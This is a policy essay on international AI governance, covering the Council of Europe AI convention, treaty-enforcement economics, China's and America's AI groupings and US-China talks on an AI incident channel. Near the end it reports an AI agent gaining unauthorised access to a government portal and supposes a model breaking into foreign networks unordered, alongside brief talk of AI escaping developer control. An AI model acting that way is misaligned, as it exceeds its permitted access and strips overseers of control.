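The Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France, Spain and Ireland, thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. The United States, Canada, Japan and Britain also wanted flexible wording. But civil society groups such as Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and ECNL asked for outright bans on some uses of AI, independent oversight, and priority for international human rights law over national discretion. They warned that a treaty without enforceable rights would be little more than a declaration of principles.

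The drafts became less specific as the talks went on, mostly in a single revision. The first version, known as the zero draft, gave rights to the "AI subject", meaning a person an AI system affects. The working draft of July 2023 dropped that term and most of the rights.

| Subject | Zero draft, June 2022 | Working draft, July 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Covered directly | No direct coverage | Each party chooses how to address their risks |
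| Knowing that one is dealing with AI | A right of the person | Still a right, unless obvious from the context | Parties "shall seek to ensure" notice, as the context requires |
| Records about the system | A right of access | Right removed | Information for authorised bodies, and for affected people "where appropriate and applicable" |
| Review by a human | A right of the person | Right removed | No such right, but people must be able to contest decisions and complain |

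Some disputes were still unresolved late in the negotiations. A December 2023 draft from the Council of Europe committee contained at least three versions of a preamble sentence about privacy.

The final text asks parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government can comply by keeping laws it already has. The explanatory report treats new and existing measures as equally sufficient, and it says the treaty is not intended to create new human rights. Each party must only assess whether it needs a ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that always decided it needed no ban would be hard to fault under this clause.

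Stoyanova argues that general obligations are not necessarily weak. The European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so its judgments could give the AI treaty's principles more precise meaning. This is plausible, but it would mainly help people in Council of Europe countries, because nobody can bring a case against the United States, Canada or Japan in that court.

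Governments also resisted detailed rules on research. Civil society groups wanted duties to begin at the design stage, but officials feared this would stifle innovation and preferred to focus on systems in use. The treaty does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, systems that become available should in principle comply, including in how they were designed. This gives developers some reason to consider the treaty early, though probably less than a duty to assess designs would have.

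The governments that wanted flexibility got most of what they asked for. The resulting weaker obligations mainly hurt people in countries without a law comparable to the AI Act, for whom a stricter treaty could have changed the most.

The gain in participation is less certain. Five of the eleven observer states have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The other governments softened the text partly to get the United States to join, but so far it has only signed, under the previous administration. Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify.

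### Companies by default or by choice

Negotiators argued hardest over how the treaty should apply to private companies, and they considered two models. Under the opt-out model, a state that joined would have to apply the treaty to companies unless it expressly exempted itself. Under the opt-in model, the treaty would cover only public authorities unless a state chose to extend it to companies.

Either model would have let the United States keep its companies outside the treaty. But claiming an exemption from a human rights treaty is more visible and harder to defend than declining to extend one. The default also determines whether the treaty covers companies in countries that never choose.

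The Commission wanted the opt-out model, which resembled the AI Act and would have made clear that companies as well as governments have responsibilities. Civil society groups agreed, arguing that most of the risks came from how companies design and use AI. The United States insisted on the opt-in model, except for companies working on behalf of public agencies, because American policy already dealt with such companies.

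Article 3 of the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature is a little more demanding than a pure opt-in. It has two parts:

- Each party must apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf.
- Each party must also "address risks and impacts" from the AI activities of other private actors, in keeping with the treaty's object and purpose.

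A party can meet the second duty by applying the treaty's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can amend the declaration at any time. Ignoring companies altogether would breach the treaty, but the explanatory report allows voluntary measures and does not necessarily require new legislation. A government could perhaps comply by encouraging an industry code of conduct.

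Hoxtell counts this as an American victory, which seems right, though the Commission obtained the general duty and the compulsory declaration. Hoxtell also attributes the coverage of government contractors to EU resistance, but the United States was prepared to accept that anyway, so the declaration looks like the more genuine concession. It at least requires each government to take a public position. The drafters also expected governments that chose "other measures" to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved.

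*Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, a notice from CAIDP, an American nonprofit that follows AI policy, reports that the Council's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted the unequal treatment of companies and public authorities. The Assembly consists of members of national parliaments.

### National security in or out

The United States wanted the treaty to cover more of national security than the EU side did. American officials gave two reasons, according to Hoxtell's interviews. First, if the treaty covered security services' use of AI, governments that violate human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on that use. Second, if the treaty was to set a global standard, democracies should not exempt themselves from it whenever they invoked national security.

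At first the Commission did not know what position it could take, because the EU was still arguing over whether the AI Act should cover national security. The Commission's original proposal for the Act excluded military uses but did not mention national security. Member governments objected that the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to them, and they widened the exclusion to all military, defence and national security purposes. They then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the Council of Europe treaty, so its negotiators could not concede the point. The United States eventually gave way.

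Under Article 3, a party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, whoever carries them out, including contractors. This exemption is given on the understanding that such activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and will respect democratic institutions. A separate paragraph excludes national defence altogether, in wording taken from the Council of Europe's founding statute.

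According to the treaty's explanatory report, the national security exemption does not cover regular law enforcement unless national security is at stake. If a police force and an intelligence agency use the same facial recognition system, the treaty still applies to ordinary police work with it. But each government will be the first to judge when national security is at stake, and civil society groups feared that governments would invoke the exemption broadly to shield abuses.

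European governments and their security services gained most from this outcome. The United States lost the argument, but the treaty's rules on joining partly address its concern about China. A country that did not help negotiate the treaty can join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, and every existing party must consent.

Civil society groups had a powerful ally in each of the two main disputes over scope. The Commission supported them on covering companies, and the United States supported them on covering national security. Both allies lost, which suggests that one government's refusal to accept a clause counted for more than another's wish to include it. The exemptions accumulated because the negotiators needed broad agreement and wanted particular states to join.

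### Who could see the drafts

According to the explanatory report, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers, and they could attend and speak in plenary sessions. But admission was slow and restrictive, because the Council's rules required a review and the agreement of every member state before a new organisation could join. More importantly, governments did the detailed drafting in a separate group that excluded non-state actors. The Commission at first favoured open drafting, but it gave in after some EU governments joined the United States and Britain in asking for confidentiality.

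Governments said they closed the drafting group mainly because their timetable was ambitious and delegations' positions had been leaking. In early 2023 the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, called the leaks unacceptable and said that delegates needed to be able to take positions "without being quoted in public". This concern is reasonable, because a delegate who has publicly rejected a clause will find it harder to accept it later in exchange for something else.

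The critics replied that the committee's own terms of reference promised civil society meaningful participation. Because the drafting papers were confidential, organisations could not consult their members about them. When the committee did send drafts out for comment, it left little time to respond. Although the need for candour can justify closed meetings, it does not justify such short deadlines. Groups often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure that governments had noticed them.

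Confidentiality has also continued after the talks. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents, the committee's secretariat replied in April 2025 that they, including the positions of individual states, were not open to the public. Without them, disputed clauses are harder to interpret, and the public cannot check who asked for the July 2023 deletions. Accounts of the bargaining therefore depend heavily on leaks and interviews. Hoxtell interviewed seven people, one of whom represented civil society and one the private sector.

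The Council of Europe has long practised this secrecy. In 1965 its Parliamentary Assembly proposed publishing the preparatory documents of treaties. The Committee of Ministers refused, but agreed as a compromise to publish explanatory reports that would help readers apply a treaty without revealing what each delegation had said. These reports are not authoritative interpretations, but courts can use them as an aid.

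### What civil society won and why companies held back

Civil society groups got some of their wording into the explanatory report, where governments were more willing to accommodate them. One example is a passage on the importance of environmental impact assessments, which the EU openly supported. Hoxtell credits the groups with two parts of the treaty itself, the understanding that national security activities will respect human rights and the impact assessments in Article 16.

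Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at risk, and require testing before a system is first used.

In November 2024 the committee published a voluntary method for carrying out the assessments. The Council of Europe had developed the method with the Alan Turing Institute. In June 2025, 100 participants from 30 countries attended a training session.

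It is hard to know how much of this the governments would have included anyway. The claim about Article 16 comes largely from the civil society representative Hoxtell interviewed, though a government participant also said the groups' arguments had influenced both documents. Unlike the campaigners at the landmine negotiations in Oslo, the groups in Strasbourg could not watch the bargaining and respond to it.

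Companies had less reason to complain. The participants included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce. They wanted a treaty that matched existing rules, did not place the same duties on every kind of company, and defined AI narrowly and clearly, as the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had done. The treaty's definition follows the OECD's revised definition of November 2023.

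Company attendance at plenary sessions fell considerably after the July 2023 working draft, which removed direct coverage of the private sector. By then, American companies expected no new rules from the treaty, and companies operating in the EU would have to comply with the AI Act in any case. Companies made little effort to change the text because governments were already writing roughly what the companies wanted. Their restraint in Strasbourg is weak evidence of how hard they lobbied over laws that would bind them directly.

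### Signatures and declarations

The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories: the EU, 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and the five observer states. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). The other four non-EU members, Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey, have not signed.

The European Commission (2025) proposed in June 2025 that the EU ratify the treaty. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU's ratification is still the only one in the register. For 5 and 9 November, the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists only entries about other treaties.

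The EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, and none of them has signed separately. As things stand, the three ratifications the convention needs from Council of Europe members must therefore come from the 15 others, such as Norway, Britain, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Commission's strategy of negotiating and joining as a bloc gave it great influence over the text, but also made the treaty's entry into force depend on countries outside the bloc.

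Only the EU, Norway and Ukraine have declarations in the register about how they will deal with private companies:

| Party | Date | Choice | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2024, on signing | Apply the treaty's main chapters to companies | None named |
| Ukraine | May 2025, on signing | Take "other appropriate measures" | None named |
| EU | May 2026, on ratifying | Apply the treaty's main chapters to companies | The AI Act, with other EU laws that may contribute |

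The EU's declaration is the most informative because it names a law, the AI Act, that people can read and regulators can enforce. It also ties the EU's treaty commitment to that law, so if the EU later weakened the act, it would weaken its main means of keeping the commitment. Norway makes the same choice in a single sentence, without explaining how it will carry it out. Ukraine's declaration mostly repeats the wording of Article 3 and doesn't specify what a Ukrainian company will have to do.

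Each party must report on its measures within two years of becoming bound and periodically after that, so more detail should come later. The other 18 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, don't have to choose until they ratify. Until then, it is unknown what the treaty would require of their companies.

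## What makes states join an agreement

The Strasbourg negotiators softened the AI convention to attract signatories, and so far only the EU has ratified it. Asking for little is the easiest way to get states to join. The alternative is to ask for more while still making membership worthwhile, which a few environmental and trade agreements have managed. Economists have a simple model of why this is difficult.

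### Barrett's self-enforcing agreement

A court can seize the assets of a company that breaks a contract, but states have no equivalent way to enforce their agreements with each other. An injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the accused state to defend itself or accept a punishment, according to a study of environmental treaties by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), therefore looked at which agreements states would keep out of self-interest. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

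The FAO gives a simple version of the model. A number of identical states share a problem such as pollution. Each chooses an effort q, and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Every state benefits from the total effort Q, whoever makes it:

payoff = bQ − cq²/2

Here b is the benefit to each state from a unit of effort, and c sets how quickly costs rise. Members of an agreement choose the effort that is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the effort that is best for itself.

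Take ten states, with b and c both equal to 1. Without an agreement, each state increases its effort until the next unit would cost more than the 1 it gets back, which happens at q = 1. Total effort is 10, and each state gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If all ten cooperate, they count the benefit to all ten, so each raises its effort to 10. Total effort is 100, and each gets 100 − 50 = 50.

If one state leaves the agreement of ten, it cuts its own effort from 10 to 1, which saves it 49.5. The remaining members now count the benefit to nine states instead of ten, so they each cut their effort from 10 to 9. Total effort falls from 100 to 82, which reduces the leaver's benefit by 18. Overall, the leaver gains 31.5 and ends up with 81.5. Every member of the full agreement has the same incentive to leave.

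| Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A state outside a three-member agreement gets 15.5. It would get 14 as the fourth member, so it stays out. A state inside the agreement gets 11.5 and would get the same if it left and the other two continued, so it has no reason to leave. The largest stable agreement therefore has three members.

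In an agreement with k members, a member gains (k − 1)(k − 3)/2 by leaving. This is zero for three members and positive for any larger number. The total number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so the limit is three members whether ten states share the problem or 190. In the example, an agreement of three raises the combined payoff of all ten states from 95 to 143, compared with 500 under full cooperation.

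A penalty of at least 31.5 on any state that left would keep every state in the full agreement. The penalty could be a fine or the loss of a benefit reserved for members. But the other members have to be willing to impose it, and the threat is not very believable if carrying it out would hurt them about as much as the state that left.

The number three comes from this formula. The FAO reports results for four formulas, with membership ranging from no states to all of them. But with many states, large agreements were stable only when full cooperation would have gained little. Barrett drew a similarly pessimistic conclusion from a second model, in which states deal with one another repeatedly and can punish a defector only if they would not rather forgive it and start again.

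Real states are not identical, and those with the most to gain will usually join first. The model also leaves out reputation, domestic politics and habit. It is therefore more useful for understanding the obstacles a treaty faces than for predicting how many states will join. It also gives reason to be suspicious of long lists of signatories. About 150 states signed the climate and biodiversity conventions of 1992, and the FAO asked whether these treaties achieved full cooperation or only recorded what states would have done anyway.

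### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

Barrett (1999) puts ozone protection in the same class as climate change. In their basic form, both resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone cooperated. Yet every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and its parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The original 1987 text required only that industrialised countries halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments turned this into a full phase-out.

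Trade restrictions are part of the explanation. From 1990 the parties had to ban imports of CFCs from states outside the treaty, and later they also banned exports of CFCs to those states and imports of products such as refrigerators that contained them. A state that stayed out would lose more suppliers and customers each time another state joined. In Barrett's example an outsider's payoff rises with every new member, but the trade restrictions tended to lower it. The restrictions were also believable, because they cost members little and protected their manufacturers from competitors who had not accepted the treaty's limits.

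Using trade limits alone to bring in poorer countries would have been harsh, because their people were just beginning to buy refrigerators. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join without money and technology. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. This is a side payment, a benefit given to a state in return for joining or complying. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Because the trade limits and the fund affected the same governments at the same time, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to their decisions to join.

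Industry also changed sides. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer of CFCs, had opposed regulation for years and had shelved most of its research on substitutes around 1980. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. In early March 1988 it rejected a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs, but later that month it announced that it would stop, after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere.

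Commercial motives, alone or alongside the science, may explain why DuPont supported a treaty restricting CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. The company feared that Congress would regulate American producers while leaving European ones alone, which an international treaty would prevent. It was also well placed to sell substitutes, but these cost more, so customers had no reason to buy them until CFCs were restricted. By the time governments tightened the treaty, DuPont, potentially its strongest opponent, could expect to profit from it.

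The Montreal Protocol also offered the United States unusually large benefits for its cost. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The agency estimated that the United States would have gained more than $1.3 trillion even if it had cut CFCs alone, so the most important participant was hardly in a prisoner's dilemma. Montreal shows that trade limits and payments can bring in reluctant states once a powerful one wants to act, but it is weaker evidence that they can persuade the powerful state itself.

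### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, which were to fall by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. China, India and other developing countries had no limits. States with limits could trade allowances, which lowered the cost of compliance, but the treaty did not penalise states for staying out. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, after heavy domestic lobbying.

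The penalty for members was not much better. A state that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the following period, plus 30%. But the state would also help negotiate that period's target, so it could ask for a looser one or refuse to take part. It could also leave the agreement, as Canada did after its emissions rose far above its limit.

Barrett, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), argued that Kyoto's limits were too generous, but that tightening them would achieve nothing unless a new treaty enforced both participation and compliance. He doubted that a strong trade restriction like Montreal's, the obvious tool for this, would be credible or legitimate. Only a short list of products contained CFCs, but making and moving almost anything emits carbon dioxide, so a comparable restriction could disrupt much of world trade, including that of the countries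 imposing it. Barrett preferred to break the problem into separate but linked agreements, for instance on individual gases.

Governments took a different approach in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each party chooses its own target and must submit a new one every five years. It has a legal duty to prepare and report on its plan, but not to meet the target. A committee can offer help to a state that falls behind but cannot punish it. Nearly every state joined. The United States has since left, rejoined and left again, without penalty under the treaty.

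The Paris Agreement has very wide participation and modest obligations, which is roughly the trade-off Barrett's model predicts. Supporters of the agreement reply that his payoffs leave out the pressure that repeated pledging puts on governments, both from one another and from their own voters. Projected warming has fallen since 2015, but the agreement is responsible for only part of that fall. Solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper over the same years, partly because of national subsidies that would have existed anyway.

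### Why trade agreements are easier to enforce

Trade agreements depend on each country's ability to keep other countries' goods out of its market. Governments cut tariffs on one another's goods in exchange for similar cuts, so the benefits go to members, and each can reverse its own cuts if the other side cheats. By contrast, a country cannot keep its neighbours from benefiting from a repaired ozone layer.

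A World Trade Organization (WTO) member that offers a lower tariff to one trading partner must generally offer it to all other members, but outsiders have no right to it. This access is valuable enough that China negotiated for 15 years before joining in 2001 and accepted far-reaching changes to its laws. Members also accept rules that some of them would never have chosen separately, such as the intellectual property rules that companies lobbied for.

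When one WTO member accuses another of breaking the rules, a panel hears the case. Under the system set up in 1995, the loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges. The ruling then took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it, so a single objector could no longer block a decision, as it could under the usual consensus rule. If the loser still did not comply, the WTO, which imposes no penalties itself, could authorise the winner to raise tariffs against the loser by an amount equivalent to the harm.

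The weak point was the appointment of judges, which still needed an ordinary consensus. The United States complained that the Appellate Body had exceeded its powers and ignored its deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. By December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear a case. A member that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the body cannot hear. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States has not joined them.

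A powerful state can disable an enforcement system without leaving the treaty if the system needs that state's consent to keep running. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting a majority appoint its inspectors or judges, although a state that expects to lose such votes may then decline to join. The WTO's other rules survived the blocking of appointments to its appeals court, and members still bring and settle complaints. Much trade cooperation seems to rest on the fear of losing a market, with the court helping to stop disputes from escalating.

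### What studies of treaties have found

Single cases like Montreal are easy to cherry-pick. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) searched for every study that had quantified a treaty's effect. They found 224, and their PNAS paper, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combines the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

One study found that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. The study also compared features that negotiators can choose, such as procedures for transparency, complaints, oversight or enforcement. Only enforcement seemed able to make treaties outside trade and finance work better.

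This agrees with Barrett, but the support is weaker than it looks. Governments decide which treaties to join and which should include penalties, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. Treaties with penalties would then have better results even if the penalties had no effect. Statistical methods can reduce this problem but not remove it. The studies also cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly 250,000 treaties in existence, presumably those with good data.

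A treaty as widely accepted as the Montreal Protocol is especially hard to evaluate because almost no countries remain outside it for comparison. Security treaties are also hard to evaluate, because there is little to count when a war or an accident doesn't happen. An average across all these treaties is a fairly poor guide to what one well-designed treaty could do.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that the treaties with effects seemed to work more through socialisation, meaning that governments take up norms from one another, than through slow legal processes, so payoffs are evidently not all that matters. Still, the Council of Europe's AI convention has neither penalties nor trade benefits, and the burden of proof should fall on anyone who expects such a treaty to change much.

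### Does the model fit AI?

AI looks easier than climate change in one respect. Barrett's model predicts the least cooperation when many states share a problem, but the United States and China hold about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The FAO finds that two identical states will both sign. With the same numbers as before, each state gets 1.5 alone and 2 in the agreement. No penalty is needed to keep a state in, because it would go back to 1.5 if it left.

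But the model leaves out the race between states. A state that stops cutting pollution saves money, and its rivals' own cuts don't weaken them. In AI, a rival's pause can be the best time to press ahead, because the more the rival holds back, the larger the lead a defector can build. Suppose a state that secretly carries on while the other holds back gains a lead worth L. Leaving now is then worth 1.5 + L, and the agreement survives only if L is at most 0.5. L could be enormous if the lead brought lasting military or economic dominance.

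L depends partly on how quickly the other side would notice and catch up, which is why so much of the debate about AI treaties concerns inspections. It also depends on what winning the race would bring. If highly capable AI is likely to escape its developer's control, the winner suffers along with everyone else, and L may be negative. Two governments would need little persuading to stop if both believed this, and would see no reason for an agreement if both thought the danger imaginary. The hard case is when one side takes the danger seriously and suspects that the other does not.

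At the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality, according to a Reuters account in The Next Web. Neither government treated AI development as something the world needs less of, like pollution. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel warned it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about AI is clear. By contrast, scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer while there was still time to reverse it, and their measurements helped persuade governments and DuPont to act.

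Trade limits like the Montreal Protocol's look more practical for AI than for carbon, because a few companies in a few countries make the advanced chips. A group that controlled the supply could refuse to sell to states that rejected its safety rules. But the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 for its own strategic reasons, and restrictions that apply whether or not China joins an agreement give it no reason to join. To turn the restrictions into an incentive, the United States would have to offer to lift some of them in return for verified restraint, which would help a rival it has been trying to hold back.

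Side payments could probably attract many of the governments whose main goal is access to AI. For now, most of these are not the governments whose restraint matters most, but their participation would still be useful if it stopped developers from moving data centres to places without rules.

DuPont could sell its customers substitutes that did nearly the same job as CFCs, but it is less clear what an AI developer could sell if it were told not to build a more capable model. It might offer a safer or more specialised one, but its investors are paying for capability, and it would expect a competitor to sell the model it had given up. Common rules for all the leading companies would remove some of the worry about competitors, as the international treaty did for DuPont.

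### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Two groups on AI with defined memberships formed in 2026, one led by China and the other by the United States. China's is more formal because it rests on a treaty. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists 37 signatories at the end of July: 16 states in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe.

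By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members, meaning states that had signed the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a Xinhua report on a foreign ministry briefing. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first state to ratify. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications.

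Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI and aims to make it available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap in access between countries, and address risks together. The organization is supposed to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help members build skills, encourage open-source development, and align national strategies, rules and technical standards.

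A Council of all the members makes decisions by consensus. If every effort to reach consensus fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. A single state therefore cannot block a decision indefinitely, whereas Russia or the United States can in the autonomous weapons talks. If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would have to attend, and as few as 18 could carry a decision.

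Magliveras has the opposite worry, that with a threshold of three ratifications the organization could begin work early but with hardly any members. Two members would be enough for a meeting.

The financing terms are flexible. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale the Council has yet to set, based on the system of the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into ten classes, plus an extra one for the least developed. The organization can also earn revenue from its projects and accept money from other governments, international bodies, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these gifts, and they must not distort the organization's purposes. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but must still pay what it owes.

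This offer is attractive to governments with few chips and few engineers. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", and that it had already made progress in Southeast Asia by helping countries develop AI skills. Members give up little in return, since none of the purposes or functions Magliveras describes requires a state to limit what it or its companies build. He thinks the Council could later adopt binding rules, and SESEC suggests that China's influence over standards could grow in the meantime. But the organization has attracted members by offering benefits without asking for restraint, so it has not yet had to deal with free riding.

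### Pax Silica

The American group is looser and more selective. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF (2026), an American technology policy institute, counted 25 signatories by August. The ten that joined in June included the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Taiwan, which manufactures most of the world's leading chips, endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate statement.

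Members benefit mainly through projects. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, listed several in an interview with the Indian news agency IANS (Prokerala, *AI security*, 2026). Besides the logistics system in Panama, they include a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines. Helberg called the partnership "very flexible" and said that members could help shape its priorities.

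A more valuable benefit would be secure access to chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that some commentators in India described Pax Silica as a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain. Such a club could in principle induce states to join an agreement, as Montreal's trade limits did. The members have the means, but they have not attached safety conditions to membership, so they have no rule on AI development to enforce.

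The group's stated attitude is closer to promoting AI growth than restraining it. At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, and Helberg said that "there's no ceiling to technology", as IANS reports in *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026).

A smaller group has since gone further on security. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) counted ten signatories by early December and mentioned a proposed fund of $250 million, though it was still unclear how governments would finance and monitor the commitments. If protecting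 technology means selling less of it to China, members will lose some business, and each will be tempted to let the others bear the cost. Such limits would restrict members' trade with a rival, but not what they build themselves.

Kazakhstan has signed both the Pax Silica declaration and the treaty founding China's organization. So far it has not had to choose between them, but it might have to if either group asked its members to give up something the other offers.

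## Direct talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have discussed AI with each other since 2024. So far they have agreed to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have not signed a treaty. Officials have claimed that the two countries agreed to more, but often only one government has made the claim.

| Meeting | Who met | What both governments confirmed | What only one side said |
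|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | US technical experts, Chinese foreign policy officials | No joint text | Each gave its own account |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | In writing: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | – |
| Beijing, 14 May 2026 | Trump and Xi | In public remarks: plans for a dialogue | US: it would help keep AI models from non-state actors |
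| New York, 20–21 September 2026 | Scott Bessent and He Lifeng | AI was on the agenda | US: it had proposed an alert system |
| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi | In writing: a dialogue and an incident channel | US: both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi | The leaders discussed AI | US: humans must be involved in military decisions |

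### From Geneva to Beijing

The Geneva talks failed largely because the two sides came to discuss different things. The United States sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted the US to lift export controls, according to *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026).

The nuclear statement six months later was more successful, but it required very little of either government. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy sensible, so they only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. The statement therefore had almost no depth, though a government that later let a machine decide whether to use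 nuclear weapons would be breaking its public word.

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. AI was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May. Semafor reported that Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would discuss best practices for keeping models like Mythos away from non-state actors. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue".

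### The incident channel

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Chinese state media confirmed only that the two sides had discussed AI-related issues. China's commerce ministry later called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already discussed AI in Geneva.

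Xi arrived in Washington three days later. Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Within hours, Xi stood beside Trump and said that AI should always remain under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The White House published a fact sheet on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own statement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two match closely, each announcing a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement used the term "AI". The difference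 is trivial in itself, but it is a reason for caution about other agreements that only one government has reported.

Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when a model from its own country causes a serious incident. One purpose is to prevent misunderstandings. If an American model broke into a Chinese network without anyone ordering it to, Beijing could mistake this for an attack by the US government. An early warning might prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it.

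Before such a warning could arrive, the company would have to notice what its model had done and tell its own government. Officials would then have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report, and send the warning to someone in the other government with the authority to act on it. The public statements cover only the existence of the channel. The White House did not define what counts as an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also leave open who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

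The definition affects which incidents a government would have to report to the other. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. The incident was serious but did not obviously threaten China, so under a narrow definition Washington would not have had to tell Beijing. Under a broader one, it would have had to warn Beijing that the same kind of agent might try Chinese systems next. Each government has a reason to prefer the narrow definition, because warning its rival would reveal what a model can do and how its developer lost control of it.

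### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

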